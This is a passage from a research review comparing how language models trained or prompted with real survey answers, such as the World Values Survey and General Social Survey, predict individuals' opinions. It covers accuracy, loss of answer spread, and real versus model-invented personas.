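| Qwen 9B, DPO | 38.4 | 53.0 | 0.73 | 0.62 |
| Tulu 70B, DPO | 49.7 | 57.9 | 0.64 | 0.50 |
| Qwen 9B, reward for the exact answer | 38.4 | 38.6 | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| Qwen 9B, reward for common answers | 38.4 | 47.5 | 0.73 | 0.21 |
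| Always the question's commonest answer | – | 52.6 | – | 0 |
| Always the country's commonest answer to the question | – | 63.2 | – | 0 |

SFT and DPO raised accuracy by 8.2 to 14.6 points on questions that the models had never seen. For comparison, the last two rows show fixed rules that ignore the profile, except that the last one uses the country. Qwen's gain of more than 14 points brought it level with the rule that gives everyone the same answer. Tulu did about five points better than that rule and about five points worse than the rule that uses the country. The rules have an unfair advantage, since Ziaei worked out the most common answers from the test data, while the trained models had to infer them. Still, a model could score 57.9% by knowing what is typical of a country and very little about individuals.

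Results for individual questions suggest that Qwen learned something narrower than people's values. After DPO, its accuracy rose from 9.9% to 47.6% on the question about homosexuality and from 18.5% to 62.8% on the one about wife-beating. On the other four questions, the change ranged from a loss of 1.1 points to a gain of 4.7. The training set included a question about divorce that uses the same ten-point scale of justifiability as the homosexuality and wife-beating questions, so Qwen may mainly have learned how respondents use that scale.

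The profiles also revealed part of the answers to two questions. Each profile includes a phrase about self-expression that comes from an index of several survey items, including the questions on homosexuality and women leaders. On the four unaffected questions, Tulu's accuracy rose from 58.7% to 64.2%, a gain of 5.5 points compared with 8.2 on all six questions. Some learning therefore carries over to new questions, but six questions are a small basis for estimating how much. The 95% confidence interval around Tulu's 57.9% runs from 52.0% to 63.8%.

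### How accuracy can rise while people disappear

Spread retention is the standard deviation of a model's predictions divided by the standard deviation of people's answers. It measures how much of the variation between people the model reproduces, which accuracy doesn't measure. Suppose ten people answer a question on a scale from 1 to 4. Two choose 1, three choose 2, three choose 3 and two choose 4, which gives a standard deviation of 1.02. A model that predicts 2 for the five people with the lowest answers and 3 for the other five is right about six of the ten. But the standard deviation of its predictions is 0.5, so its spread retention is 0.5 / 1.02 = 0.49.

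A model that predicted 2 for everyone would be right three times and have a spread retention of 0. A model that assigned the ten real answers to people at random would have a spread retention of exactly 1, but would be right only 2.6 times on average. A spread retention of 1 therefore doesn't show that the model matched the right opinions to the right people. Ziaei calculated spread retention separately for each country and question, then averaged the results.

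The most accurate model, Tulu after survey training, had a ratio of 0.50. A model can gain accuracy by narrowing the spread of its answers. Suppose 60% of people with a given profile choose one answer and 40% choose another, and nothing in the profile distinguishes the two groups. A model that gives everyone the majority answer is right 60% of the time, but it stereotypes them and never produces the answer that 40% chose. A model that gives the two answers in their true proportions, without knowing who holds which, is right only 0.6² + 0.4² = 52% of the time.

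The effect was much stronger outside the West. The table shows Tulu after survey training and Ziaei's estimate of how much spread would remain if every answer were the best single guess from the profile, which is the average answer of people who share that profile.

| Country | Accuracy (%) | Spread retention | Best guess from the profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 53.5 | 0.87 | 0.35 |
| Australia | 57.5 | 0.79 | 0.35 |
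| United States | 53.1 | 0.73 | 0.41 |
| Kenya | 51.7 | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| Ethiopia | 66.5 | 0.16 | 0.38 |
| Nigeria | 60.9 | 0.11 | 0.31 |

The model predicts Nigerians' answers more accurately than Britons', but it gives 660 Nigerian respondents nearly the same answers, with 11% of their real spread. The most extreme case is the question about wife-beating. Tulu predicted "never justifiable" for all 1,544 respondents in the 11 countries that included the question, as did GPT-4o, which had no survey training. That prediction was right about 79% of the time, but Kenyans' mean answer was 3.44 out of 10. Developers may well want an assistant to hold that view, but it is the wrong prediction for the respondents who answered differently.

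Most of this narrowing happened before survey training. Tulu 3 is a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 that the Allen Institute for AI trained to be an assistant, and Ziaei could test it at each stage. Before assistant training, Llama's answers varied slightly more than people's (a ratio of 1.22), for both Western and non-Western countries. After the first stage of assistant training, the ratio was 0.81 for Western countries and 0.43 for the others. Survey training lowered these further, to 0.76 and 0.33. It still moved the model's answers closer to the human distributions overall, because it corrected where the answers were centred while shrinking their range.

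### Whether survey training has to narrow the answers

Part of the loss is unavoidable for a model that must give one answer per person. A sixty-word profile can't determine what someone thinks, so people with identical profiles disagree, but the model's best guess is the same for all of them. Ziaei estimates that such guesses would keep about 0.31 of the human spread on average. In Nigeria, Ethiopia and Kenya, the spread of the model's answers is below the country's estimated limit, so the model fails to use differences that the profiles contain. In the Western countries, the spread is about twice the limit, which is more than the profiles can justify. The model could be exaggerating what a profile implies or adding noise.

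Ziaei tested whether the missing variety was still present in the models' probabilities. At a sampling temperature of 0, a model always gives its most probable answer, and at 1 it draws answers in proportion to their probabilities. The models had become nearly certain of their answers, so raising the temperature from 0 to 1 changed only 3.7% of Tulu's predictions and moved its spread retention from 0.50 to 0.51. For the DPO version of Qwen, spread retention rose from 0.62 to 0.65, but the distribution of answers matched people's no better.

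The DPO loss given earlier explains how this could happen, although Ziaei did not inspect the probabilities directly. Take again a question with two options, A and B, and a profile whose holders split 60 to 40 in favour of A. Then A is the preferred reply in 60% of the pairs. The loss is lowest when

σ( β [ g(A) − g(B) ] ) = 0.6, so g(A) − g(B) = ln(0.6 / 0.4) / β

Ziaei set β to 0.05, which makes the gap 0.405 / 0.05 ≈ 8.1. This multiplies the odds of A over B by e^8.1, or about 3,300, so a model that began undecided would end up choosing A more than 99.9% of the time. Real training stops well short of this point but moves toward it, and a larger survey would not change the target. SFT's loss is instead lowest when the model gives A a probability of 0.6.

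The reinforcement learning runs did not help either. Rewarding exact matches left Qwen almost unchanged. Ziaei suggests that this reward is inconsistent because people with identical profiles give conflicting answers. Another reward was based on how common each answer was in the respondent's country, so a model could maximize it by always giving the most common answer. It raised accuracy by 9.1 points but cut spread retention to 0.21.

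Results with SFT are more encouraging. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, 2026) trained four small models on the World Values Survey and two American surveys. Each prompt described a demographic group, and they measured how often two independent answers would match. If a group splits 60 to 40, two of its members agree 0.6² + 0.4² = 52% of the time. A model that splits 90 to 10 would agree with itself 82% of the time, for a ratio of 1.58 to the human rate. Before training, three of the four models had median ratios between 1.61 and 2.92. After training on more than about 3,000 examples, every model's median was within 10% of the ideal ratio of 1 on every survey.

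Small datasets could make the problem worse. One Qwen model began close to the human level, rose to a ratio of 2.22 early in training on the General Social Survey, and then recovered. Skobelev and colleagues also prove that the gap between model and human agreement must shrink towards zero as the model's distribution approaches the human one. Training on survey answers therefore does not inherently cause the narrowing.

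Their result and Ziaei's are compatible because Skobelev and colleagues used the probabilities of all the options, while Ziaei's main figures come from the single most probable answer. A model that correctly predicts a 60 to 40 split in a group will still choose the majority answer every time at temperature 0. Ziaei ran the temperature test only on the two DPO models, so the SFT model may have kept more variety in its probabilities than its figure of 0.68 suggests. Skobelev and colleagues checked calibration on new respondents, which is an easier test than new questions.

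Calibrated probabilities are most useful for distributional pluralism. They matter less for a single user, because an accurate estimate that 40% of people like her disagree with the majority doesn't show whether she does.

### Training on people who agree

Another way to handle conflicting answers is to remove them. In *DVMap*, Zhu, Ren and colleagues (2026) used answers to 16 World Values Survey questions in 10 countries. They described each respondent by 11 characteristics, including country, religion, income, occupation and education, and left out attitudes. When people with the same profile disagreed on a question, the researchers discarded that profile's answers to it. They then used reinforcement learning to train Qwen 3 models to reason about how the characteristics might affect a person's answer, and rewarded them for matching the recorded answer.

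DVMap's consensus filter removed only about 9.2% of the data. Just 32.8% of the samples shared a profile with another respondent. The rest came from people with unique profiles, who passed the filter automatically because no one else's answers could conflict with theirs. The "high-consensus" data therefore consists largely of single individuals' answers, including their quirks.

The test covered profiles, countries and categories of value that were absent from training. On unseen profiles, the 8-billion-parameter model was right 48.6% of the time, compared with 48.5% for GPT-4o and 45.1% for DeepSeek-v3.2. On eight unseen countries, including Nigeria, Iran and Australia, training raised accuracy by 16.2 points for the smallest model (0.6 billion parameters) and 5.3 for the largest. Accuracy also rose on seven unseen categories of value, but the two larger models' distributions of answers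 there moved slightly further from the human one.

The strict filter accounts for a modest share of the gain. The 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy on unseen profiles was 44.3% before training, 46.5% after Zhu and colleagues trained it on groups with a majority view, and 47.9% with the strict filter. Ziaei attributes the failure of reinforcement learning to conflicting answers, which give no stable signal. That explanation fits the 1.4 points the filter adds, but it doesn't explain why training also worked without the strict filter.

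The test profiles also came from the filtered data, so the model was never tested on groups whose members disagreed. It does badly where people disagree, and its accuracy was lower when respondents' answers were spread more evenly across a question's options (a correlation of −0.86). Zhu and colleagues say that DVMap captures social roles rather than individual psychology. A user whose opinions are unusual for her age, income and religion gains little from such a model, though a profile with real answers ought to help her most.

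### Whether the answers fit together

Predicting each answer separately can produce a combination of answers that no real person would hold. In *Beyond Marginal Distributions*, Williams, Weeber and colleagues (2026) tested for this by checking whether answers that are correlated among people are also correlated in a model's responses. In many societies, for instance, groups that value obedience also value religion.

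One study compared two ways of getting Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft model, to answer 193 World Values Survey questions as members of ten groups, such as Germans, liberals and women. The first was a persona prompt. The second was OpinionGPT, a set of adapters for the same model, each trained on posts from one group's section of Reddit. Because OpinionGPT learned from these posts rather than from survey answers, it is indirect evidence here.

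OpinionGPT matched the distribution of answers to single questions better than persona prompting for eight of the ten groups. That advantage mostly disappeared when Williams and colleagues compared the correlations between answers to different questions with those in the human survey. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, two random halves of the human survey scored 0.999, persona prompting 0.63 and OpinionGPT 0.59. When the researchers grouped the questions into 12 broad topics, the scores fell to 0.36 for persona prompting and 0.45 for OpinionGPT.

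These correlations are computed across the averages of ten groups, so they show whether a model reproduces the tendency of more religious groups to be more traditional, but not whether its answers for one person fit together. A model could predict six answers fairly well and still describe a collection of unrelated opinions. Ziaei and DVMap report no check for this.

### Learning to use a person's earlier answers

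A profile can also consist of the answers themselves. In *Spectrum Tuning*, Sorensen, Newman and colleagues (2025) built training sequences that begin with a description of a task or person, followed by questions and answers. Many of the sequences contain one person's responses, so the model can use the earlier answers to predict the later ones. They drew on more than 40 sources, from opinion surveys to random number draws, and kept the training and test sources separate. One test task was to predict a respondent's answers to the World Values Survey from up to 21 of their earlier answers.

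Ordinary assistant training had weakened this ability. Across 76 comparisons of three model families, it significantly lowered accuracy in 35 and raised it in 7. On the World Values Survey task, the models trained with Spectrum Tuning were right 42% to 44% of the time, 2 to 4 points more than the assistant versions. Their confidence also matched their accuracy much more closely. For Google's Gemma 3, the average gap between the two was 22 percentage points in the assistant version and less than one point after Spectrum Tuning.

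Compared with the original pretrained models, however, Spectrum Tuning raised accuracy by 3.2 points for Qwen and by half a point or less for Gemma and Llama. It mostly avoids a loss that assistant training causes. A model can also predict survey answers well without predicting people's preferences between chatbot replies. On that task, Gemma's assistant version was right 44.6% of the time and its Spectrum-tuned version 38.6%, although for Qwen the Spectrum-tuned version did better.

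In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) trained models on questions about everyday decisions. Each question offered two actions, one for each end of a cultural dimension such as individualism versus collectivism, and they trained the models to choose the same end every time. Within a small fraction of the first pass through the data, the models chose that end on nearly all new questions. With more training, they could no longer follow an explicit instruction to answer from the opposite end. This happened with SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning.

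Mostly, the models had stopped recognising which action matched the requested perspective. Less often, they refused outright to choose it. Dierking and colleagues then trained Llama 3.1 to identify the matching action for both perspectives. Its ability to follow either one rose from near zero to over 90%, while its default answers changed little. The recognition task was worded much like the test, which may explain some of the recovery.

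The training data were one-sided, and the main experiment used no respondents' answers. A smaller version with Pew survey questions gave similar results. PLURAL's country adapters, which received no profile, are closer to this design than Ziaei's models, so they may have lost some pluralistic steerability while their default values shifted. When the prompt contains a profile and respondents disagree, the training signal varies by person, which should preserve steerability. But when nearly everyone gives the same answer, the signal is one-sided regardless of the profile.

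### The comparison with invented answers

These experiments don't show that any of the gains came from the answers being real, because the researchers didn't train a matching model on invented answers. Ziaei's design could include this control, which PLURAL also lacked. If Tulu also gained about eight points when trained on a language model's guesses at the 15 training questions, the real answers would have contributed little beyond practice with the scales. Qwen's pattern of gains makes this plausible.

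*Spectrum Tuning* comes closest to such a control. Sorensen and colleagues trained one set of models on 3,900 sequences of tasks with a single right answer, and another on 3,900 sequences from their own collection of varied human and random data. Both sets of models adapted to new tasks from examples in the prompt almost equally well, but the models trained on varied data matched a population's distribution of answers more closely, with a divergence of 0.086 against 0.111 for the others.

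Most tests of survey training here also ask the model another question with fixed options, often from the same survey and on the same scale. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that such tests can't measure how a model writes for a particular person in open conversation. Dierking and colleagues compared fixed-option answers with open-ended ones and found that some models no longer chose the opposing action from a list but could still argue for it in their own words, although that ability also declined with further training.

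## What prompting studies show about the information in real and invented profiles

Persona prompting shows how much a profile reveals about a person. Researchers give a model different profiles of the same person, keep everything else fixed, and check which profile brings the model's answers closest to the person's own. These experiments take little compute, and a few compare real profiles with invented ones, but they don't show whether training would teach a model the extra information.

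### What a model adds when it writes the persona

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch*, varied how much of a persona a language model had written. For each US state, they drew 1,000 people from Census Bureau data, with only basic facts such as age, sex and race. A model then added measurable details such as income and occupation, chosen from fixed lists, followed by subjective ones such as party and hobbies, and finally a free-form description. The template for the measurable and subjective details came from PERSONA, the census-based collection described earlier. The same model or others simulated these people's votes in the 2016, 2020 and 2024 presidential elections.

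The plain census personas came closest to the real results. The more text a model had written, the further left the simulated electorate moved, until every state voted Democratic in the simulated 2024 election. In that case, Llama 3.1 70B both wrote the personas and cast the votes. But the bias persisted when Li and colleagues had each of their models vote as personas that the others had written. One further model, Yi-34B, leaned strongly to the right, so the direction of the error depends on the model.

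The descriptions grew more positive and more subjective as the model added detail. They often used words such as "love", "proud" and "community" and almost never mentioned hardship. Li and colleagues think these cheerful, emotional portraits skew the personas' answers, especially on social issues. On 20 questions about everyday subjects, the richer personas more often chose an expensive green car over a cheap one and *La La Land* over *Transformers*. The researchers had no human answers to those questions, so they also compared the personas' answers to 500 Pew survey questions with those of real Americans. Across the elections and the surveys, they report a substantial bias that model-written detail made worse.

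None of these personas contained a political opinion that a real person had expressed. The study therefore shows that invented detail can be worse than no detail, but not how much recorded answers would add. This matters for training because developers use similar methods to produce profiles in bulk. If those profiles follow the same pattern, a model trained on them will mostly learn to adapt to contented people.

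### Measuring what a profile reveals

In *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*, Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025) directly measured the information in a profile, using existing judgements such as answers to opinion polls and ratings of whether a comment is toxic. Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model, read some of a person's ratings and wrote a short description of the values that might explain them, called a value profile. A smaller model, the decoder, then predicted the person's other ratings from this profile.

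They trained one decoder for each kind of input: nothing about the person, demographic details, the value profile, or the raw ratings. So this is not pure prompting, although the people in the test were absent from the training data. For each hidden rating, they took −log p, where p is the probability that the decoder gave to the rating the person actually chose. The average of these values is the loss, L. The usable information in a profile is the amount by which it lowers the loss:

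I(profile) = L(nothing) − L(profile)

Suppose a decoder given no information about a person always assigns the actual rating a probability of 0.50. The probability rises to 0.64 with the value profile and 0.70 with the raw ratings. The corresponding log losses are 0.69, 0.45 and 0.36. The profile therefore provides 0.25 nats of information and the raw ratings provide 0.34, so the profile keeps about 73% of the information in the ratings.

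In the four large datasets that Sorensen and colleagues used, Gemini's profiles kept more than 70% of the information that the decoder could get from the ratings. A short paragraph can therefore replace a long list of answers while losing only a modest amount of that information, which is convenient for a system message. However, what the decoder could get from the ratings may be a small part of what there is to know about someone. One of the four datasets contains no individual people. Sorensen and colleagues treated each value, right or duty in it as a separate rater.

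Demographic details held less usable information than value profiles in every dataset that included them except OpinionQA, a collection of Pew survey questions with Americans' answers. OpinionQA's demographic details include political affiliation, which predicts political opinions well. The exception matters because OpinionQA is the dataset most like the World Values Survey. Sorensen and colleagues also sorted its respondents into eight types and gave everyone in each type the same profile. These shared profiles predicted answers about as well as individual ones, and the types largely followed ideology. On political questions, much of the information in a personal profile may therefore be the person's political leaning, which can be stated in one line.

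### Interviews, survey answers and self-descriptions

*AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024; substantially revised November 2026) has the richest data. An AI voice interviewer spoke with 1,052 American adults for about two hours each about their life stories and views on society. The participants then answered the General Social Survey, took a personality test and played five economic games for real money. They repeated these tasks two weeks later, which showed how consistent their own responses were.

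Claude Opus 5.5 then answered as each person, using one of five descriptions. Park and colleagues withheld the person's answer to the question under test and removed questions that largely repeated other questions or the interview.

| What the model received | General Social Survey, accuracy (%) | Personality, correlation | Economic games, average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic details | 60.4 | 0.73 | 0.27 |
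| A paragraph the person wrote | 59.7 | 0.75 | 0.27 |
| Survey answers | 69.3 | 0.82 | 0.29 |
| Interview | 69.4 | 0.83 | 0.28 |
| Survey answers and interview | 72.8 | 0.86 | 0.29 |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5 | 0.95 | 0.21 |

Always giving the sample's most common answer to each survey question would score 59.3%, so demographic details added about one point and survey answers added ten. Survey answers did as well as the two-hour interview and are much cheaper to collect, which is good news for survey-grounded profiles. Interviews predicted more about people's background, work and religion, while survey answers predicted more about attitudes, so the two together predicted better than either alone.

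The profiles in the second row were real, in that each participant wrote a paragraph about themselves, but they were no more useful than a list of demographic details. A profile has to contain information related to the questions that follow, and people may leave that out when they describe themselves briefly.

The richer descriptions also made the answers more personal. For comparison, Park and colleagues ran a generic simulation with no information about the person. With demographic details, the model's answers matched the generic simulation's 75% of the time and the actual person's only 61%. With survey answers and the interview together, they matched the generic simulation's 64% of the time and the person's 73%. Spread retention rose from 0.70 to 0.87.

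In the economic games, where people choose how much money to share, invest or keep, no description predicted choices better than demographic details did. Predicting the average choice for everyone would give an error of 0.28. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews reveal how people see themselves but not how they act when money and reputation are at stake. Predicting answers to one questionnaire from answers to another is easier, and most of the evidence for grounded profiles comes from predictions of this kind.

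*Identity from the Outside* (2026) gives the study's original headline result as about 85% for simulations based on interviews and 70% for those based on demographic details, where 100% is the person's own consistency. The same calculation on the revised figures gives 87% (69.4 / 79.5) and 76% (60.4 / 79.5). The advantage of interviews has therefore shrunk from about 15 points to 11, mostly because the demographic simulation improved.

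Park and colleagues also fine-tuned an open model, Qwen 3.5 with 27 billion parameters, on some participants' answers and tested it on other participants. With interviews and survey answers in the prompt, training raised accuracy from 69.0% to 75.2%. A version trained with demographic details alone reached only 62.2%. Training can evidently help a model use a rich profile. But the model learned from other people's answers to the same questions that were in the test, and they didn't train a version with invented profiles.

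### Answers about other subjects

In Park and colleagues' study, the survey profile and the test questions came from the same battery of questionnaires. In *Data-Driven Personas for Survey Simulation* (2026), Lee, Perelli and colleagues studied profiles and test questions that came from different sources. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote personas from real people's film reviews, shopping records and answers to other surveys. It also invented personas for each demographic group from the group's description alone. The study is one of the few to compare real and invented profiles directly.

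For each group, such as women or people aged 30 to 49, 30 simulated respondents with different personas predicted how likely each answer was. Lee and colleagues averaged the predictions and compared them with the group's real answers. Their main measure, total variation distance, is the share of answers that would have to change for the two distributions to match. These are some of the results for the General Social Survey:

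| Source of the personas | Distance from real answers |
|---|---|
| No persona, one demographic attribute | 0.151 |
| Answers to a Pew survey, sorted by the person's real demographics | 0.154 |
| Invented by the model | 0.160 |
| Shopping records | 0.163 |
| Answers to a Pew survey, sorted by inferred demographics | 0.167 |
| Film reviews | 0.169 |

A single attribute, such as "You are male", did better than all the personas. Across the five test surveys, the invented personas came closer to the real answers than personas from real data in 24 of 30 comparisons. Lee and colleagues ran most conditions only once and many of the gaps are tiny, but real data from another domain gave no general advantage.

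Much of the problem came from sorting the personas into demographic groups, because the model had to infer each person's demographics from the data and sometimes placed a woman's persona among the men. When Lee and colleagues sorted the survey-based personas by the respondents' real demographics, these personas beat the invented ones in 9 of 12 comparisons, up from 3. Part of a survey's value is therefore that it records respondents' demographics.

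Answers from the target survey helped more. Lee and colleagues built personas from each person's real demographics and their answers to between 20% and 80% of the General Social Survey questions, then tested them on the rest. These personas beat the single attribute once they covered 40% of the questions. With 80%, they did better in each of three random splits, by 0.111 to 0.131 in the best case. These results all concern groups of Americans, so they don't show whether any single simulated respondent resembled a real one.

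In *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?*, Jia, Sharma and colleagues (2026) tested how well personas predict individuals' survey answers. They built the personas from answers people gave before 2023 in a Dutch panel that surveys the same households repeatedly, then used them to predict the same people's later answers. In one test, they used answers from one-off surveys on various topics to predict answers to the panel's regular questions on subjects such as health, work and politics.

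GPT-5.4 matched 47.8% of people's answers when given no information about them. This rose to 50.7% with background details, 52.1% with a written summary of their earlier answers, and 53.1% with the most relevant earlier answers added as well. Years of survey history therefore added 2.4 points beyond background details. The overall distribution of answers improved much more, with the gap between simulated and real answers to a question falling from 0.530 to 0.306 on a measure where 0 is a perfect match.

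Jia and colleagues also grouped respondents by similarity, once using their real answers and once using the simulated ones. The two groupings had almost nothing in common. Predictions were best where most people gave the same answer and worst for people with unusual answers, who ought to benefit most from a personal profile.

Survey answers gained about nine points over demographic details in Park and colleagues' study and about two in this one. Much of that difference is probably due to how similar the questions were, although the countries, models and time gaps also differed. Requests to an assistant differ even more from a questionnaire than the Dutch surveys did from one another.

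The case for grounding is stronger across countries. *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* (Abels, Fernandez Domingos and colleagues, 2026) turned World Values Survey respondents' answers on a small set of core values into written descriptions, then had 12 models predict other answers from the same survey. In ten countries, including Ghana, Jordan and Japan, these personas estimated national averages better than a country label or demographic details in most cases. The gains were largest for countries that models represent poorly. Adding the person's nationality to a value persona made little difference, so the values already captured most of the information in the label. The simulated answers were still less varied than people's, and the study didn't test invented personas.

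### The typical answer in place of the person's

A model can use a grounded profile and still misrepresent the person it describes. For *Answering the persona, not the person*, Suchecki and Florès (2026) built 14,000 personas from European Social Survey respondents in 28 countries, one per respondent. Each persona listed 31 of the respondent's answers, 21 of them about personal values, and no model wrote or reworded any of the text. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini answered 15 attitude questions in the role of each respondent.

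Suchecki and Florès compared the models' results with the person's real answers and with the typical answer for the profile, which they estimated with a regression on all the respondents. The results correlated more strongly with the typical answer (0.59 for Gemini and 0.55 for GPT-5-mini) than with the person's real answers (0.28 and 0.26).

Some of that weakness comes from the profile, because people with the same 31 characteristics still disagree. Even the regression's predictions correlated with people's answers at only 0.44. The models did worse, capturing about 8% of the variance in those answers (0.28²), against 19% for the regression (0.44²).

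The models relied too heavily on the profile. The persona accounted for 19% of the variation in real people's answers, but produced 2.4 to 3.2 times as much variation in the simulated ones. Gemini and GPT-5-mini gave most weight to whichever value sounded closest to the question, and treated a loose tendency as a rule. For instance, people who say that following traditions matters to them are somewhat more likely to be religious, but a model may portray nearly all of them as devout. Asking GPT-5-mini the same question several times didn't restore the missing variety, since its answers barely changed between runs.

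Suchecki and Florès doubt that a more detailed persona would recover the individual. Park and colleagues' results suggest that it can, at least in part, because their simulations agreed with the person more than with the generic version when given a two-hour interview and a long questionnaire. They used far longer profiles and a much newer model, and some of the answers in the profiles were on similar subjects. A short profile of general values, which is closer to what a developer would put in a system message, is likely to produce the exaggerated version.

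Models tend to exaggerate, so a strong reaction to a profile is poor evidence of a faithful one. *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared versions of the same model before and after assistant training. It measured how much each version's answers changed with the persona and how well they matched Americans' answers in OpinionQA. In six of eight comparisons, the more responsive version matched people's answers less well. In the worst case, Qwen 2.5, its loss was 1.41 higher on the same kind of logarithmic scale that Sorensen and colleagues used, so it gave people's actual answers about a quarter of the probability that the other version did (e^1.41 is about 4).

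The more responsive version was always the trained one, so the comparison can't separate responsiveness from the other effects of training. The loss from choosing the more responsive version came mostly from overconfidence, and it almost vanished when Zhou and colleagues adjusted each version's temperature to fit human data.

Changing the temperature can't correct a mistake about which group agrees more with a statement, because it makes every prediction more or less certain without changing the order. On a separate set of questions, the models got the direction of differences between groups right only 57% to 70% of the time, where random guessing would be right 50% of the time. Two random halves of the human respondents agreed on the direction 95% of the time. A persona prompt that says someone is old or young therefore often moves these models the wrong way. The models have only 7 to 9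 billion parameters, and larger ones may do better.

### Whether the model already holds the profile

Mahbub, Pei and Feng (2026), in *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment*, question whether developers need real answers at all. They argue that pretrained models have already learned what many groups value from the vast amount of text they have read by people of many cultures and outlooks. Developers, they argue, can elicit this knowledge without asking anyone.

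Their method takes a group, such as Nigerians, and a list of survey questions. It starts with random answers and asks a base model, one that has had no assistant training, how probable each answer is given all the others. The method then changes answers one at a time to raise the total

Σ log p(answer i | all the other answers)

and sometimes accepts a change for the worse so that the search doesn't get stuck. The result is a set of answers that fit together, in the model's estimation, as one group's outlook. Mahbub and colleagues put these answers in the prompt as examples, and the assistant version of the model then predicts the group's answers to new questions.

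| Test | Examples with inferred answers | Examples with human answers |
|---|---|---|
| National opinion in 13 countries, accuracy (%) | 71.7 | 71.2 |
| US party supporters' opinions, accuracy (%) | 81.9 | 81.0 |
| Choosing the reply a type of user prefers, accuracy (%) | 78.7 | 79.2 |
| Written replies that represent a political group, score out of 5 | 4.29 | 4.44 |

The inferred answers did about as well as the human ones, and both did much better than naming the group alone. Consistency seemed to matter more than correctness. Mahbub and colleagues made a second set of examples that had as many correct answers but were less consistent, and accuracy on the two opinion tests fell by about eight points.

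If this holds more widely, a survey is mainly useful for checking profiles of well-documented groups, and a developer could get the profiles from a base model. It would also be more likely that the survey's questions, rather than its answers, explain why PLURAL's survey-grounded pairs beat the PersonaHub pairs in India. The control with invented answers could check this, but it is untested.

This would also fit the results of Li and colleagues' simulated elections. Li and colleagues asked assistant models to write lively descriptions, while Mahbub and colleagues drew answers from base models and required only that the answers be consistent. If so, invented profiles could be bad because of how developers usually invent them.

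The method failed for countries with little coverage in the models' training data. For Nigeria, the inferred answers gave no significant improvement over naming the country. Mahbub and colleagues then replaced the model's least certain answers with human ones. Four such answers brought accuracy for Nigeria to 70%, compared with 42% for four answers to randomly chosen questions. Abels and colleagues also found that real values helped most for poorly represented countries. For these groups, a few well-chosen questions may help more than a full questionnaire.

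Model size also matters. Only the largest model in the study, with 70 billion parameters, fully matched human answers on national opinion, and the smallest often did worse with inferred examples than with none. Zhou and colleagues' base models, which were about as small, got the direction of group differences right only 54% to 70% of the time.

A larger limitation is that the "human answers" in these tests were each group's most common answers, so the method could match them perfectly and still be wrong about everyone in the minority. Mahbub and colleagues leave individual users to future work. Maximising coherence could even make individual profiles worse, because real people are less consistent than models predict. In Park and colleagues' data, the average correlation between pairs of survey answers was 0.12 among the participants and 0.36 when a model answered from their demographic details.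 A search for the most predictable combination of answers would tend to exclude a respondent who is, for example, devout but relaxed about divorce and suspicious of the church.

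## Why a fixed-choice answer may not be what a person wants in conversation

Most of the evidence so far is about how well a profile predicts answers to other survey questions. People usually ask an assistant for help with a particular problem, and critics of closed-ended questions doubt that survey answers reveal what help they want. Suppose a mother answers the World Values Survey. The interviewer shows her eleven qualities that children can learn at home and asks her to choose up to five that are especially important. She chooses obedience. Two years later, her 15-year-old son lies about where he spent Saturday night, and she asks an assistant what to say to him.

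The critics make several independent arguments. Some imply that the survey recorded a person's values badly. According to others, even accurately recorded values don't determine what the person wants now.

### Someone else wrote the options

The sociologists Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser tested how much the options matter by asking people the same question with and without a list of answers. *Other Problems with Polls*, part of a psychology textbook, gives their results for a question about what children most need to be prepared for life. 61.5% of people chose "to think for themselves" when it was on a list, but only 4.6% mentioned it when there was no list.

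It isn't obvious which figure is closer to the truth. A list reminds people of things they value but wouldn't have thought of, but it also lets them agree with a phrase that sounds good. An unprompted answer reflects whatever occurred to the person first. In a passage that Rosenfeld Media quotes, Schuman and Presser wrote that their results "fail to provide strong support for the superiority of open questions", but that giving up open questions altogether would be a serious mistake.

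The options offered also affect people's answers. In ARK's *Northern Ireland Social Attitudes Survey* (1993), respondents chose between two aims for children, and 43% preferred obedience to thinking for themselves. The US General Social Survey asks people to rank five aims, and according to Religion News Service few Americans say that learning to obey is important. The two populations also differ in other ways, so the contrast is only suggestive.

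Honesty isn't among the eleven qualities on the mother's list, so if she cares most that her children tell the truth, she may have ticked obedience as the nearest option. Kellogg Insight's *Answering Unasked Questions* (2012) describes a related bias, which David Gal and Derek Rucker traced to respondents' frustration when a survey leaves out issues that matter to them. The mother could also pick only five qualities, so one she left out may still matter a great deal to her.

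These faults would do less harm if they shifted everyone's answers equally, because the differences between people would remain. But Schuman and Presser (1977), in *Question Wording as an Independent Variable in Survey Analysis*, found that some choices of question form may also change how strongly answers correlate with education. A developer who relies on one form may therefore misjudge which people value obedience, as well as how many do.

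### Answers formed on the spot

Many people change their answer when they hear the same question again. Zaller and Feldman (1992), in *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response*, give two examples from 1980. Americans answered questions about relations with Russia and about government services twice, six months apart. Only about half gave the same answer both times, and about 30% would have done so by chance. This gives a Cohen's kappa of (0.5 − 0.3) / (1 − 0.3), or about 0.29.

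*The nature of belief systems in mass publics* (Converse, 1964) attributed unstable survey answers to people who have no real opinion and politely pick an option almost at random. Researchers call these answers non-attitudes. Others, including Christopher Achen, replied that people's opinions are stable and that vague questions cause the fluctuation. If Achen is right, combining several answers on the same subject cancels much of the error, and a profile drawn from a few hundred answers should be fairly sound. If Converse is right about a given respondent, that person has no opinion for the combined answers to reveal.

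Zaller and Feldman proposed that most people hold conflicting considerations on most issues and answer by averaging whichever ones come to mind. Recent thoughts come to mind more easily, so an earlier question can change a later answer. In a Cold War experiment, 37% of respondents said they would allow communist reporters into the United States when asked that question first, compared with 73% of those first asked whether American reporters should be allowed into Russia.

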